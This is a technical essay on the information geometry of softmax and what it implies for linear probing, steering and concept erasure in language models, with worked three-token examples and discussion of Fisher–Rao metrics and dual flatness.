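# Whether linear interventions on language model representations are valid, given the geometry of the softmax output

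## Language model representations, softmax and the linear methods

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The network represents the text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers often work directly on these vectors to learn what information they hold or to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. They most often use linear methods: taking a vector's dot product with a fixed vector, adding a fixed vector to it, or removing its component along a fixed vector.

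These linear methods come from Euclidean geometry, where the size of a step does not depend on where it starts. The model's last operation, the softmax, turns a vector into probabilities, and equal steps in the vector can change the probabilities by very different amounts. With two possible outputs, for example, adding 1 to the log-odds (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other) raises an output's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%. The question is which linear methods remain valid despite this, and in what sense.

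### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position in the text a transformer starts from an embedding, a vector that training has assigned to the token there. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. With h_ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ and F_ℓ for that layer's computation, the update is

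h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the network normalises the residual stream, bringing its entries to a standard scale, and multiplies the result by a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) gives both steps as an equation. Almost all recent transformers also normalise the input to each block, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), but the stream itself is not normalised until the end. A vector added to the stream is therefore rescaled at least once before it reaches the output.

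The vector after that last normalisation is the final representation, λ. The output layer's vector for token y is the token vector γ_y, also known as the token's unembedding. Their dot product λ·γ_y is the token's logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′)

In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow the context "He is my": "father" with logit 2, "friend" with logit 1 and "mother" with logit 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logit of "mother" rises to 2 and the other logits stay the same, "father" and "mother" get 42% each, and "friend" falls to 16%. The probability of "friend" changes because all tokens share one denominator, whose logarithm is the log-normaliser A(λ), so no token's probability can change on its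 own.

Ratios are simpler. When one divides the probability of "mother" by that of "father" the denominator cancels, which leaves

log [P(mother | λ) / P(father | λ)] = λ·(γ_mother − γ_father)

The log-odds between any two tokens are thus exactly linear in λ. This is the strongest justification for linear methods, but it applies only to comparisons between tokens at the last layer.

### The linear representation hypothesis

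Linear structure first drew attention in word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that the well-known GloVe embeddings reached 75% accuracy on word analogies, but less than 30% on a larger benchmark.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to concepts such as sentiment, tense or the language of a text, and holds that they correspond to directions in a model's vector space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. They specify it through counterfactual pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "father" and "mother". They then separate three claims that had shared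 the hypothesis's name. In the subspace version, the differences between the vectors of all such pairs point the same way. In the measurement version, a linear function of the representation predicts the concept. In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that a specially chosen inner product unifies the three versions at the last layer when it replaces the ordinary dot product as the measure of lengths and angles.

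Using Google Scholar searches, Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers treat the hypothesis as justification for using linear tools, without testing it. Lee and colleagues object that the usual version is almost impossible to refute. There are already counterexamples to the strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction. No counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because it allows for other features that aren't. They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim.

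The same information can look nonlinear under one description and linear under another, so a claim that a model represents something linearly needs to name the feature. For example, researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

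Lee and colleagues also distinguish how a representation forms from how the network uses it. A classifier can show that a concept is linearly decodable from a vector, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the rest of the network relies on that information when it computes an output.

### Three linear methods

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's vectors. For a concept W that is either present (1) or absent (0), the standard logistic form is

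P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here β is the probe vector and b is a constant offset, both learned from labelled examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, because they measure the network without influencing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' validation error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But a probe uses any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including accidental correlations in the training data. If the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for gender may partly measure language.

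Additive steering changes the vector instead of measuring it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually a difference of class means, the average representation over texts that express the concept minus the average over texts that do not. For gender, the two sets might contain openings like "She is the" and "He is the". The number α sets the strength. One can also add a probe vector β to λ, giving λ + tβ, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call Euclidean steering in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Practitioners mostly add their vectors at an intermediate layer, and the remaining layers transform the change before it reaches λ.

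Concept erasure aims to remove a concept altogether. Its simplest form projects out one direction, a vector u of length one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Projecting u = (1, 0) out of h = (3, 4) gives h′ = (0, 4). Since u·h′ is now zero for every input, a classifier that relied on u alone gives the same output for all of them. Another classifier may still find the concept along a different direction. INLP therefore repeatedly fits a classifier and projects out what it used. A later method, RLACE, searches directly for the smallest subspace whose removal prevents linear prediction of the concept.

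Steering and erasure often use the same vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment on models' refusal to answer requests, in which the experimenters estimated a single difference of means. They steered the model by adding this vector to activations, where its length affects the result, and erased refusal by projecting the vector out, where only its direction matters, and both interventions worked.

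### Measuring a change in the output

To say how much an intervention has altered a prediction one needs a measure of difference between two probability distributions. The standard one in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. For example, a model might assign two outputs a probability of 50% each, and an intervention might shift these to 90% and 10%. If P is the original distribution and Q is the new one, the forward divergence D(P ‖ Q) is 0.51 (in natural logarithms) and the reverse divergence D(Q ‖ P) is 0.37. If the intervention instead shifts the probabilities to 99.9% and 0.1%, the forward divergence rises to 2.76, but the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum in this example.

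Forward KL penalises an intervention for removing probability from outputs that used to be likely, and it grows without limit as the new probability of such an output approaches zero. Reverse KL penalises adding probability to outputs that used to be unlikely. If the intervention in the last example were reversed, so that it spread a 99.9% prediction evenly over both outputs, the reverse KL would be 2.76 instead of the forward KL. The choice of which KL to minimise therefore determines which side effect one tolerates.

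The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of a later vector with respect to an earlier one, so adding a small δ at an intermediate layer changes λ by approximately Jδ. The covariance matrix of a random vector shows how its coordinates vary together and how much the vector varies along any direction. The output Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of the token vector when the token is drawn with the model's own probabilities. It determines how much a small change in λ alters the prediction.

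### What "valid" can mean

Whether a linear method is valid depends on what one asks of it, and at least four demands are in circulation.

A probe used just to read representations needs to be accurate only on the inputs of interest. Using it for steering requires more, because steering moves λ to places where the probe had no training data. Park, Nief and colleagues assume for their main theorem that the probe's formula holds everywhere in the space. They call this requirement stringent and say it isn't guaranteed to hold in practice.

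An intervention reaches its target if the concept actually changes. In theory, adding a multiple t of the probe vector β to λ nearly guarantees this. As t increases, β·λ rises steadily, so the predicted probability of the concept approaches 1. If the probe is correct, the true probability also approaches 1.

That argument doesn't guarantee that the rest of the output stays the same. In the example "He is my", the ideal change from male to female moves the probability of "father" to "mother" and leaves that of "friend" unchanged. Any other change in probability is off-target. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states this requirement, in effect, as P(z | λ + αv) = P(z | λ) for every other attribute z. The intervention theorem of Park, Choe and Veitch guarantees only a weaker condition, that the odds within other pairs stay the same. For example, a gender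 vector of the right kind doesn't change the odds of "king" against its French equivalent "roi", but both words can still lose probability to a third.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both whether an intervention changes its target property (completeness) and whether it leaves other properties alone (selectivity). The paper tests interventions on BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences, using examples such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The interventions were meant to change the model's encoding of the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the nearby noun ("keys"), and separately trained probes checked both. The paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for being perfectly selective. No method was reliable at every layer,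 and gains on one score tended to lower the other. The study covers a small model and two grammatical properties, and it measures encodings inside the network more than output probabilities, but it is direct evidence that success on the target is a poor guide to whether other properties were left alone.

Doubling every λ and halving every token vector leaves all logits and predictions unchanged, but a steering vector of length 1 added to λ then has half its former effect. More generally, Park, Choe and Veitch show that applying any invertible matrix A to the token vectors and its inverse transpose to λ leaves every probability unchanged. Most such transformations change angles as well as lengths. Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity which varies between equivalent descriptions is a property of the description, not of the function the model computes.

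One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model. Yao and colleagues grant this, but ask anyone who generalises from that geometry to show that it is stable across training runs. Coordinates are also less arbitrary in practice than the theory suggests, because individual axes of the residual stream have special significance in trained transformers. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to the optimiser used in training. But the fact that an optimiser favours an axis is no reason to think that Euclidean length along it measures anything about the output.

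### Why geometry came under suspicion

Linear methods work often enough that people keep using them. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and strengthened it, which turned the model's text towards the bridge. However, Park, Nief and colleagues describe linear methods as often brittle and usually weaker than fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that this is because the methods are based on the wrong geometry. In their view, two representations should count as close when they lead to similar output distributions, as measured by KL divergence, and Euclidean distance does not track this. The argument applies exactly to vectors that feed a softmax directly, as λ does. Most steering takes place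 earlier in the network, where they leave the geometry as an open problem.

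## The geometry that the softmax layer gives to representations

If we call two final representations close when they lead to similar predictions, the softmax formula determines how close they are. We can calculate this closeness from the log-normaliser A alone.

### From the log-normaliser to KL divergence

The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log P(y | λ) = λ·γ_y − A(λ), where A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y)

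Training fixes the token vectors, so A depends on λ alone. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇A(λ) = Σ_y γ_y exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′) = Σ_y P(y | λ) γ_y = φ(λ)

φ is the expected token vector, the average of the token vectors weighted by the model's probabilities. When the model gives "father" a probability near 1, φ is close to that token's vector. When the model splits the probability between "father" and "friend", φ lies between their vectors.

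The KL divergence from the prediction at λ to the prediction at λ′ is the average of log P(y | λ) − log P(y | λ′), with the probabilities at λ as weights. In that average the logits contribute (λ − λ′)·φ(λ), and the two values of A are constants, so

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

The KL divergence is the height of the graph of A above its tangent plane at λ, measured at the point λ′, where the plane has the value A(λ) + φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ). A is convex, so its graph never dips below the plane and the divergence is never negative. Mathematicians call this height the Bregman divergence of A, and usually write its arguments in the opposite order to those of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues start their argument about steering from this identity between the two divergences.

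Every smooth convex function has a Bregman divergence. For ½‖λ‖², the divergence is ½‖λ′ − λ‖², half the squared Euclidean distance, and the function's gradient is λ itself. Euclidean geometry would therefore be exactly right if the log-normalizer A were ½‖λ‖². But A is nearly linear where one token dominates the softmax sum, because it nearly equals that token's logit, which is linear in λ. In such a region, even a long step may hardly change the prediction.

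For small steps only the second derivative of A matters. The derivative of P(y | λ) with respect to λ is P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ), so differentiating φ gives

H(λ) = ∇²A(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ)(γ_y − φ)ᵀ

This is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current prediction, the output Fisher matrix of the previous section. For a small step δ, the KL divergence is approximately

D(P_λ ‖ P_{λ+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ = ½ Var(δ·γ_y)

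Since δ·γ_y is the change in token y's logit, the KL divergence caused by a small step δ is, to second order, half the variance of the logit changes. The same form appears in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The divergence is zero if the step raises all logits equally. It is small if the step changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens and they stay unlikely, whatever the step's Euclidean length. The reverse KL divergence has the same second-order term, so the choice between forward and reverse matters only for larger changes.

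Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the quadratic formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi added small vectors at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, and predicted their effect by carrying the output Fisher matrix back to those layers. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The vectors were deliberately small, so this result does not extend to the larger ones often used for steering.

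### A model with three tokens

A model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors is small enough to check by hand. The earlier "He is my" example becomes such a model once its three tokens have vectors:

γ_father = (0, 0), γ_mother = (1, 0), γ_friend = (0.9, 1)

We can place "father" at the origin without loss of generality, because adding the same vector to all token vectors leaves the softmax unchanged. The vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father" is (1, 0), so the first coordinate of λ is the log-odds of "mother" against "father". The vectors for "friend" and "mother" have almost the same first coordinate, although "friend" has nothing to do with being female. Overlaps like this make steering difficult later on.

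Suppose the model now gives "father" 89%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 10%. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are log(0.01/0.89) = −4.49, which is λ₁. Those of "friend" against "father" are log(0.10/0.89) = −2.19, which must equal 0.9λ₁ + λ₂, so λ₂ = 1.85. Hence

λ ≈ (−4.49, 1.85)

φ = 0.01·(1, 0) + 0.10·(0.9, 1) = (0.10, 0.10)

H = [[0.081, 0.080], [0.080, 0.090]]

The top left entry of H, for example, is the variance of the first coordinate: 0.01·1² + 0.10·0.9² − 0.10² = 0.081.

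The diagonal entries are almost equal, so steps along the two axes have similar effects. Steps along the two diagonals don't. The steps (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) both have Euclidean length 0.71, but they lead to very different predictions:

| Step from λ | father | mother | friend | KL divergence | ½ δᵀHδ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 89.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 0.053 | 0.041 |
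| (0.5, −0.5) | 88.9% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |

The step (0.5, 0.5) changes the output distribution over 30 times as much as (0.5, −0.5). Both raise the logit of "mother" by 0.5, which has little effect because "mother" has a probability of only 1%. But (0.5, 0.5) also raises the logit of "friend" by 0.95, while (0.5, −0.5) lowers it by only 0.05. The quadratic formula gets the ratio about right but underestimates the larger change by about a fifth.

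The KL divergence of a step depends on its starting point as well as its direction. At λ = (0, 0), all three tokens have probability 1/3, and the step (0.5, −0.5) has a KL divergence of 0.032, 20 times its value at the original λ.

In real models, the effect of a step also depends on its direction. Picozzi standardised the token vectors and then computed the eigenvalues of the output Fisher matrix, which measure the effect of steps along its principal directions. The eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank from the 2nd direction to the 80th, in models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so the 80th direction has around a fortieth of the effect of the 2nd. Standardising removes some of the unevenness that comes from the token vectors, so these figures don't directly give the ratio for unstandardised steps in λ.

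### Chentsov's theorem

So far, H depends on choosing to measure change by KL divergence. One could instead use the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities or two lists of logits. The main argument for H is Chentsov's theorem.

The theorem concerns Riemannian metrics. A Riemannian metric assigns an inner product to every point of a space, which gives a length to each small step from that point and an angle to each pair of steps. On probability distributions, the Fisher–Rao metric gives a small change dp the squared length

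Σ_y dp(y)² / p(y)

For a softmax output, dp(y) = P(y)(γ_y − φ)·δ. Substituting this into the Fisher–Rao metric gives δᵀHδ, so the output Fisher matrix H is that metric written in the coordinates λ.

Dowty (2017) explains in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* that, in the theorem's version for finite sets of outcomes, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under every sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the outcome that keeps all the information about which distribution produced it. Suppose the word "friend", with probability p, were split into two words, "friend" and "buddy", that always shared its probability in the ratio 6 to 4. Learning which of the two occurred would reveal nothing more about the distribution, so the split should not affect any distance. The Fisher–Rao metric is unchanged because its term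 dp²/p becomes (0.6dp)²/(0.6p) + (0.4dp)²/(0.4p), which equals dp²/p. In the sum of squares for Euclidean distance, the corresponding term falls from dp² to 0.52dp², so Euclidean distance between probabilities depends on how the vocabulary is divided into words.

*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) derives a related form of the theorem, which requires only that processing the outcomes, for example by merging tokens, never increases the metric. Fisher–Rao is again the only metric that meets this condition. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that the theorem requires every probability to be positive. A softmax with finite logits always satisfies this requirement.

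The metric also doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for λ. In the earlier example, where λ is doubled and the token vectors are halved, each step δ doubles but H falls to a quarter of its value, so δᵀHδ stays the same. Picozzi concludes that the space of predictions has a privileged geometry even though the space of activations has none. To compare models, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between each model's predictions for every pair of contexts in a shared set. The rankings of pairs by distance had an average correlation of 0.88 across ten models with different architectures, compared with 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. Some of this agreement is expected, because models that predict the same language well must make similar predictions, but the output geometry is still more stable across models than Euclidean geometry at a middle layer.

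Several things remain open after Chentsov's theorem, and one needs them to turn a metric into a steering method.

Chentsov's theorem covers only small changes. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) shows that a class of divergences, including forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, reduces to the same Fisher metric for small steps. For large steps these divergences differ, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The theorem also doesn't determine which paths through the space count as straight.

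Later versions of the theorem, for more general sets of outcomes, demand invariance across many unrelated families of distributions. Dowty points out that this leaves room for some other natural metric on an individual family, such as the predictions of a single model. Dowty's own version narrows this gap for exponential families, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The predictions of a softmax layer form such a family, provided the token vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane. This version involves only the family itself and families derived from it, such as the distributions of n independent draws, for which the squared lengths must be n times as large. Under these assumptions and a mild continuity condition, the Fisher metric is again unique up to scale.

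Of the assumptions behind Chentsov's theorem, invariance is the most doubtful for language models because it treats tokens as labels without meaning. If "dad" and "invoice" start with equal probabilities, moving 5% of the probability from "father" to "dad" counts as the same size of change as moving it to "invoice". Judging the first change harmless and the second a failure requires a measure that accounts for meaning, which Chentsov's theorem cannot provide.

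Other metrics are also reasonable. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* compares the Fisher metric with the Aitchison metric, which measures Euclidean distance between lists of logits after subtracting each list's average. In terms of λ, the Aitchison metric is proportional to the covariance of the token vectors when all tokens are equally likely, so it doesn't depend on the current prediction. The two metrics are the ends of a family indexed by the softmax temperature, the number that divides all the logits. As the temperature grows, the prediction becomes nearly uniform and the Fisher metric, suitably rescaled, approaches the Aitchison metric. The inner product that Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2023 also doesn't depend on the current prediction.

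In the three-token model, the covariance under equal probabilities implies that the step (0.5, 0.5) changes the prediction only 2.4 times as much as (0.5, −0.5), whereas H at the original prediction implies that it changes it 30 times as much. A constant metric is a poor guide to how much a particular step will change a particular prediction, though it may be useful for comparing concepts across many contexts.

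### What "curved" can mean here

Papers often describe the geometry of softmax as curved or non-Euclidean, and readers may take this to mean that straight lines in λ are illegitimate. At least four different claims are involved, and they have different consequences. (Whether the activations that occur in practice lie on a curved surface is another question again.)

The weakest claim, that the right metric is not the ordinary dot product, is true whenever H differs from the identity matrix. This claim doesn't imply curvature, because a linear change of coordinates turns any constant metric into the ordinary dot product. If H were the same everywhere, one could transform λ once and then use Euclidean methods.

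H varies from point to point, as the step with a 20-fold difference showed, but a metric can vary without any curvature. *The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* (Nielsen, 2021) gives the example of a flat plane in polar coordinates. A small change of angle covers a distance proportional to the radius, so the metric varies even though the plane is flat. The softmax with two tokens is a similar case. If their token vectors are 0 and 1, H is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Measuring position by 2 arcsin √p instead of λ makes the metric constant.

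With three or more tokens, no change of coordinates can do this for the full set of distributions. That is the claim of Riemannian curvature, and it has a simple proof. Replace each probability p(y) by 2√p(y). A small change in the new coordinate is dp(y)/√p(y), so the Fisher–Rao length becomes ordinary Euclidean length. The squares of the new coordinates always add up to 4, because the probabilities add up to 1. The set of distributions is thus part of a sphere of radius 2, which has curvature 1/4, and the shortest path between two distributions is an arc of a great circle. Its length is

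2 arccos Σ_y √(p(y) q(y))

For three tokens, the distributions fill one eighth of the sphere. At each of its three corners, one token has probability 1. All three angles are right angles, so they add up to 270° instead of the 180° of a flat triangle. Each corner is a distance of π from the other two, and no finite λ reaches any of them.

A real model's predictions cover only part of the corresponding sphere. Park and colleagues work with a language model that has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and final representations of about 2,000 dimensions, so its possible predictions form a surface of much lower dimension than the set of all distributions. That surface can bend within the sphere, so its curvature need not be 1/4.

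The fourth claim is that the softmax family is dually flat. This seems to contradict the third claim, but both are true because a geometry has a connection as well as a metric. The metric gives lengths and angles. The connection is a rule for carrying a direction from one point to the next, and it determines which curves count as straight. Nielsen presents the two as independent. A connection is flat if carrying a direction around any small loop brings it back unchanged.

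The softmax family has two flat connections, each with its own geodesics. The e-geodesics are straight lines in λ, along which the log-odds between any two tokens change at a constant rate. The m-geodesics are straight lines in φ, along which the expected token vector changes at a constant rate.

The metric determines a third connection, the average of the other two, which gives the shortest paths. This connection is usually not flat. For example, an arrow carried around the edge of the eighth of a sphere described above comes back turned by 90°.

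The curvature of the Fisher–Rao metric is therefore not a reason to reject a straight line in λ. It is generally not the shortest path, but it is a natural one for a softmax model. Park and colleagues write that a flat geometry cannot capture the structure they find. It would be more exact to say that a single Euclidean geometry cannot, because in Euclidean geometry φ equals λ, so straight lines in λ and in φ would coincide. Someone who wants to intervene chooses between these two lines, which can pass through very different predictions.

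### Two ways to go from one prediction to another

Given two final representations λ₀ and λ₁, one can average them directly or average their expected token vectors:

λ_t = (1 − t)λ₀ + tλ₁

φ_t = (1 − t)φ(λ₀) + tφ(λ₁)

In the three-token model, suppose one prediction gives "father" 70%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 29%, and another swaps the values for "father" and "mother" but leaves "friend" at 29%. Halfway along the straight line between them in λ, the probabilities are proportional to the geometric means of the endpoint values, which are √(0.70 × 0.01) = 0.084 for both "father" and "mother" and 0.29 for "friend". Dividing by their sum, 0.457, gives 18% each for "father" and "mother" and 63% for "friend". Halfway along the straight line in φ, the probabilities are the ordinary averages, 35.5% each for "father" and "mother" and 29% for "friend".

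The probability of "friend" therefore more than doubles on one path and stays constant on the other. The increase follows from the convexity of A. At the midpoint in λ, each token's logit is the average of its two endpoint logits, but A is lower than the average of its endpoint values. A token with the same probability at both ends must then be more probable in between, and here its probability rises by a factor of 1/0.457, or 2.19.

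Park and colleagues characterise λ_t as the point that minimises the weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences, D(P ‖ P₀) and D(P ‖ P₁), and φ_t as the point that minimises the weighted sum of the forward ones, D(P₀ ‖ P) and D(P₁ ‖ P). The straight line in λ therefore favours outputs that both endpoints allow, while the straight line in φ keeps the outputs of either endpoint. They compare the first path to logical AND and the second to logical OR.

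The midpoints in the example show the trade-off, and the shortest Fisher–Rao path falls between the other two:

| Path | father | mother | friend | Average reverse KL | Average forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight in λ | 18% | 18% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Shortest (Fisher–Rao) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Straight in φ | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29% | 1.03 | 0.44 |

The example also illustrates a version of Pythagoras's theorem that holds in dually flat spaces. Let P₀ be the first endpoint, Q the midpoint in φ and M the midpoint in λ. The difference in φ between P₀ and Q is (0.345, 0), and the difference in λ between Q and M is (0, 1.45) in absolute value. Their dot product is zero, so the KL divergences add up exactly, with D(P₀ ‖ M) = D(P₀ ‖ Q) + D(Q ‖ M), or 0.68 = 0.44 + 0.24. The right angle is between a difference in φ and a difference in λ, so stating the theorem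 requires both kinds of coordinates. This is why it can matter whether a steering method adds its vector to φ or to λ.

Park and colleagues show the same contrast in trained models. In a language model, they interpolated between a context that favoured "Paris" and one that favoured "Berlin". Near the midpoint in λ, both city names lost much of their probability, and words that fitted either context, such as "the" and "called", became more probable. Both city names stayed probable along the path in φ.

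Park and colleagues repeated this with CLIP, a model that matches texts with images and can assign softmax probabilities to a set of images. The midpoint in λ between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more probable than either caption did. The midpoint in φ spread the probability over the pictures that suited one caption or the other. These are individual examples, and they don't report how often the pattern holds. Neither path is better in general, but someone looking for an image that suits both captions would want the straight line in λ.

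Park and colleagues also describe the interpolation in φ as a linear mixture of the two distributions. That description is exact in the three-token model, because a two-dimensional λ can produce any distribution over three tokens with positive probabilities. With hundreds of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, no λ can produce the mixture in general. Among the distributions the model can produce, the midpoint in φ then gives the one with the same expected token vector as the mixture. It is also the closest to the mixture in forward KL, since the average of D(P₀ ‖ P) and D(P₁ ‖ P) differs from D(mixture ‖ P) only by a constant.

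The member of the family closest to a mixture can still be far from it. Suppose a one-dimensional model has three tokens with vectors −1, 0 and 1. At λ = −3 it gives them probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, and at λ = 3 the same values in reverse. An equal mixture of these two predictions would give the middle token about 5%. Interpolating halfway in φ instead averages the expected token vectors of the endpoints, which gives 0. The only prediction in the family with that expected vector is the uniform one, so the middle token gets 33%. Interpolating halfway in λ gives the same result, because that midpoint is also 0. How closely interpolation in φ preserves the outputs of both endpoints therefore depends on where the token vectors lie, and has to be measured for each model.

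## Probe directions and steering directions

A probe vector that detects a concept in a representation may not change that concept as intended when added to the representation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that steering methods often reuse probe directions. This can fail because a probe vector is a different kind of object from a step between representations. It can also fail for a statistical reason, since the pattern that best detects a concept may differ from the pattern that changes with it.

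### Vectors and covectors

The quantities in a shopping basket and their prices are both lists of numbers, and the total cost is the sum of each quantity times its price. Suppose the basket holds 1 kg of flour at €2 per kg. In grams, the quantity is 1,000 and the price is €0.002 per gram, so the cost is still €2. But adding the price to the quantity gives a result that depends on the unit. In kilograms the sum is 3, which would triple the flour, while in grams it is 1,000.002, which would barely change the amount.

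A probe β assigns the score β·λ to a representation λ. A step from one representation to another is a vector, and a linear function that maps every such step to a number is a covector. The probe is a covector because its weights serve only to produce the score. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore describe the sum λ + β as a "type mismatch".

Language models have a similar freedom of units, because replacing every γ by Mγ and every λ by M⁻ᵀλ, for an invertible matrix M, changes no logit. To keep its scores, the probe has to become Mβ:

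(Mβ)·(M⁻ᵀλ) = βᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀλ = β·λ

Probe vectors thus transform as token vectors do, while λ transforms in the opposite way. In the new coordinates the steered representation is M⁻ᵀλ + Mβ. Multiplying by Mᵀ brings it back to the original coordinates, where it is

λ + MᵀMβ

This equals λ + β for every probe only if M is a rotation or a reflection.

In the three-token model, the difference between "mother" and "father", β = (1, 0), can serve as the gender probe. If M subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, "friend" moves from (0.9, 1) to (0, 1), while the other two tokens and β stay the same. All predictions and probe scores are unchanged. However, adding β raises the logit of "friend" by 0.9 in the original coordinates and does not change it in the new ones, while the logit of "mother" rises by 1 in both. Adding the probe direction can therefore have different effects in two models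 that behave identically and whose probes agree on every input.

Turning a probe into a step requires a metric. If Q is its matrix, a step δ has the squared length δᵀQδ. Among all steps of a given length, some step raises the probe score β·δ the most. At that step Qδ must be proportional to β, so the step is a multiple of

δ = Q⁻¹β

If Q is the identity matrix, the step is β itself. Adding a probe vector therefore amounts to assuming that Euclidean length measures the cost of a step. If Q is the output Fisher matrix H, the step H⁻¹β raises the score most for a given small KL divergence. This step doesn't depend on the coordinates: H becomes MHMᵀ, so H⁻¹β becomes M⁻ᵀH⁻¹β, which is how a step should transform. (Dual steering follows this direction at every point of its path.)

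### Operations that need a metric

The same distinction sorts the everyday operations on representations:

| Needs no metric | Needs a metric |
| --- | --- |
| A probe's score and accuracy | The length of a probe or steering vector |
| The log-odds between two tokens | The cosine similarity of two probes or two steering vectors |
| Adding the difference between two representations | Adding a probe vector |
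| Whether two steering vectors are parallel | Whether two steering vectors are orthogonal |
| Which representations have a given probe score | Which of these is nearest to the current one |

Cosine similarity can change greatly with the choice of coordinates. In the original coordinates of the three-token model, the vectors for "mother" and "friend" have a cosine of 0.67. After the change of coordinates they are orthogonal, although the model behaves exactly as before.

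The last row matters most for steering. The representations with probe score c form a hyperplane, and someone who wants to change the concept and little else will look for the point on it nearest to the current λ₀. With metric Q, that point is

λ₀ + Q⁻¹β (c − β·λ₀) / (βᵀQ⁻¹β)

All metrics give points with the same probe score, but the points differ in everything else. Euclidean distance gives additive steering.

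Training the probe can also introduce a metric. Training often penalises the squared length of β to prevent overfitting. If one coordinate of λ doubles, the probe needs only half the weight on it, and the penalty on that weight falls to a quarter, so training will rely more on that coordinate. Picozzi measured a related effect in a regularised steering step. After a change of coordinates, transforming the regulariser to match reproduced the original direction to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the regulariser to the identity matrix instead changed the step by an amount comparable to the step itself.

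Leaving out the penalty doesn't always solve this. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can often separate the training classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, for separable classes, a logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. The margin is the distance from the dividing hyperplane to the nearest examples, so it depends on a metric too. The probe's accuracy can still be taken at face value, but its direction partly reflects the coordinates used in training.

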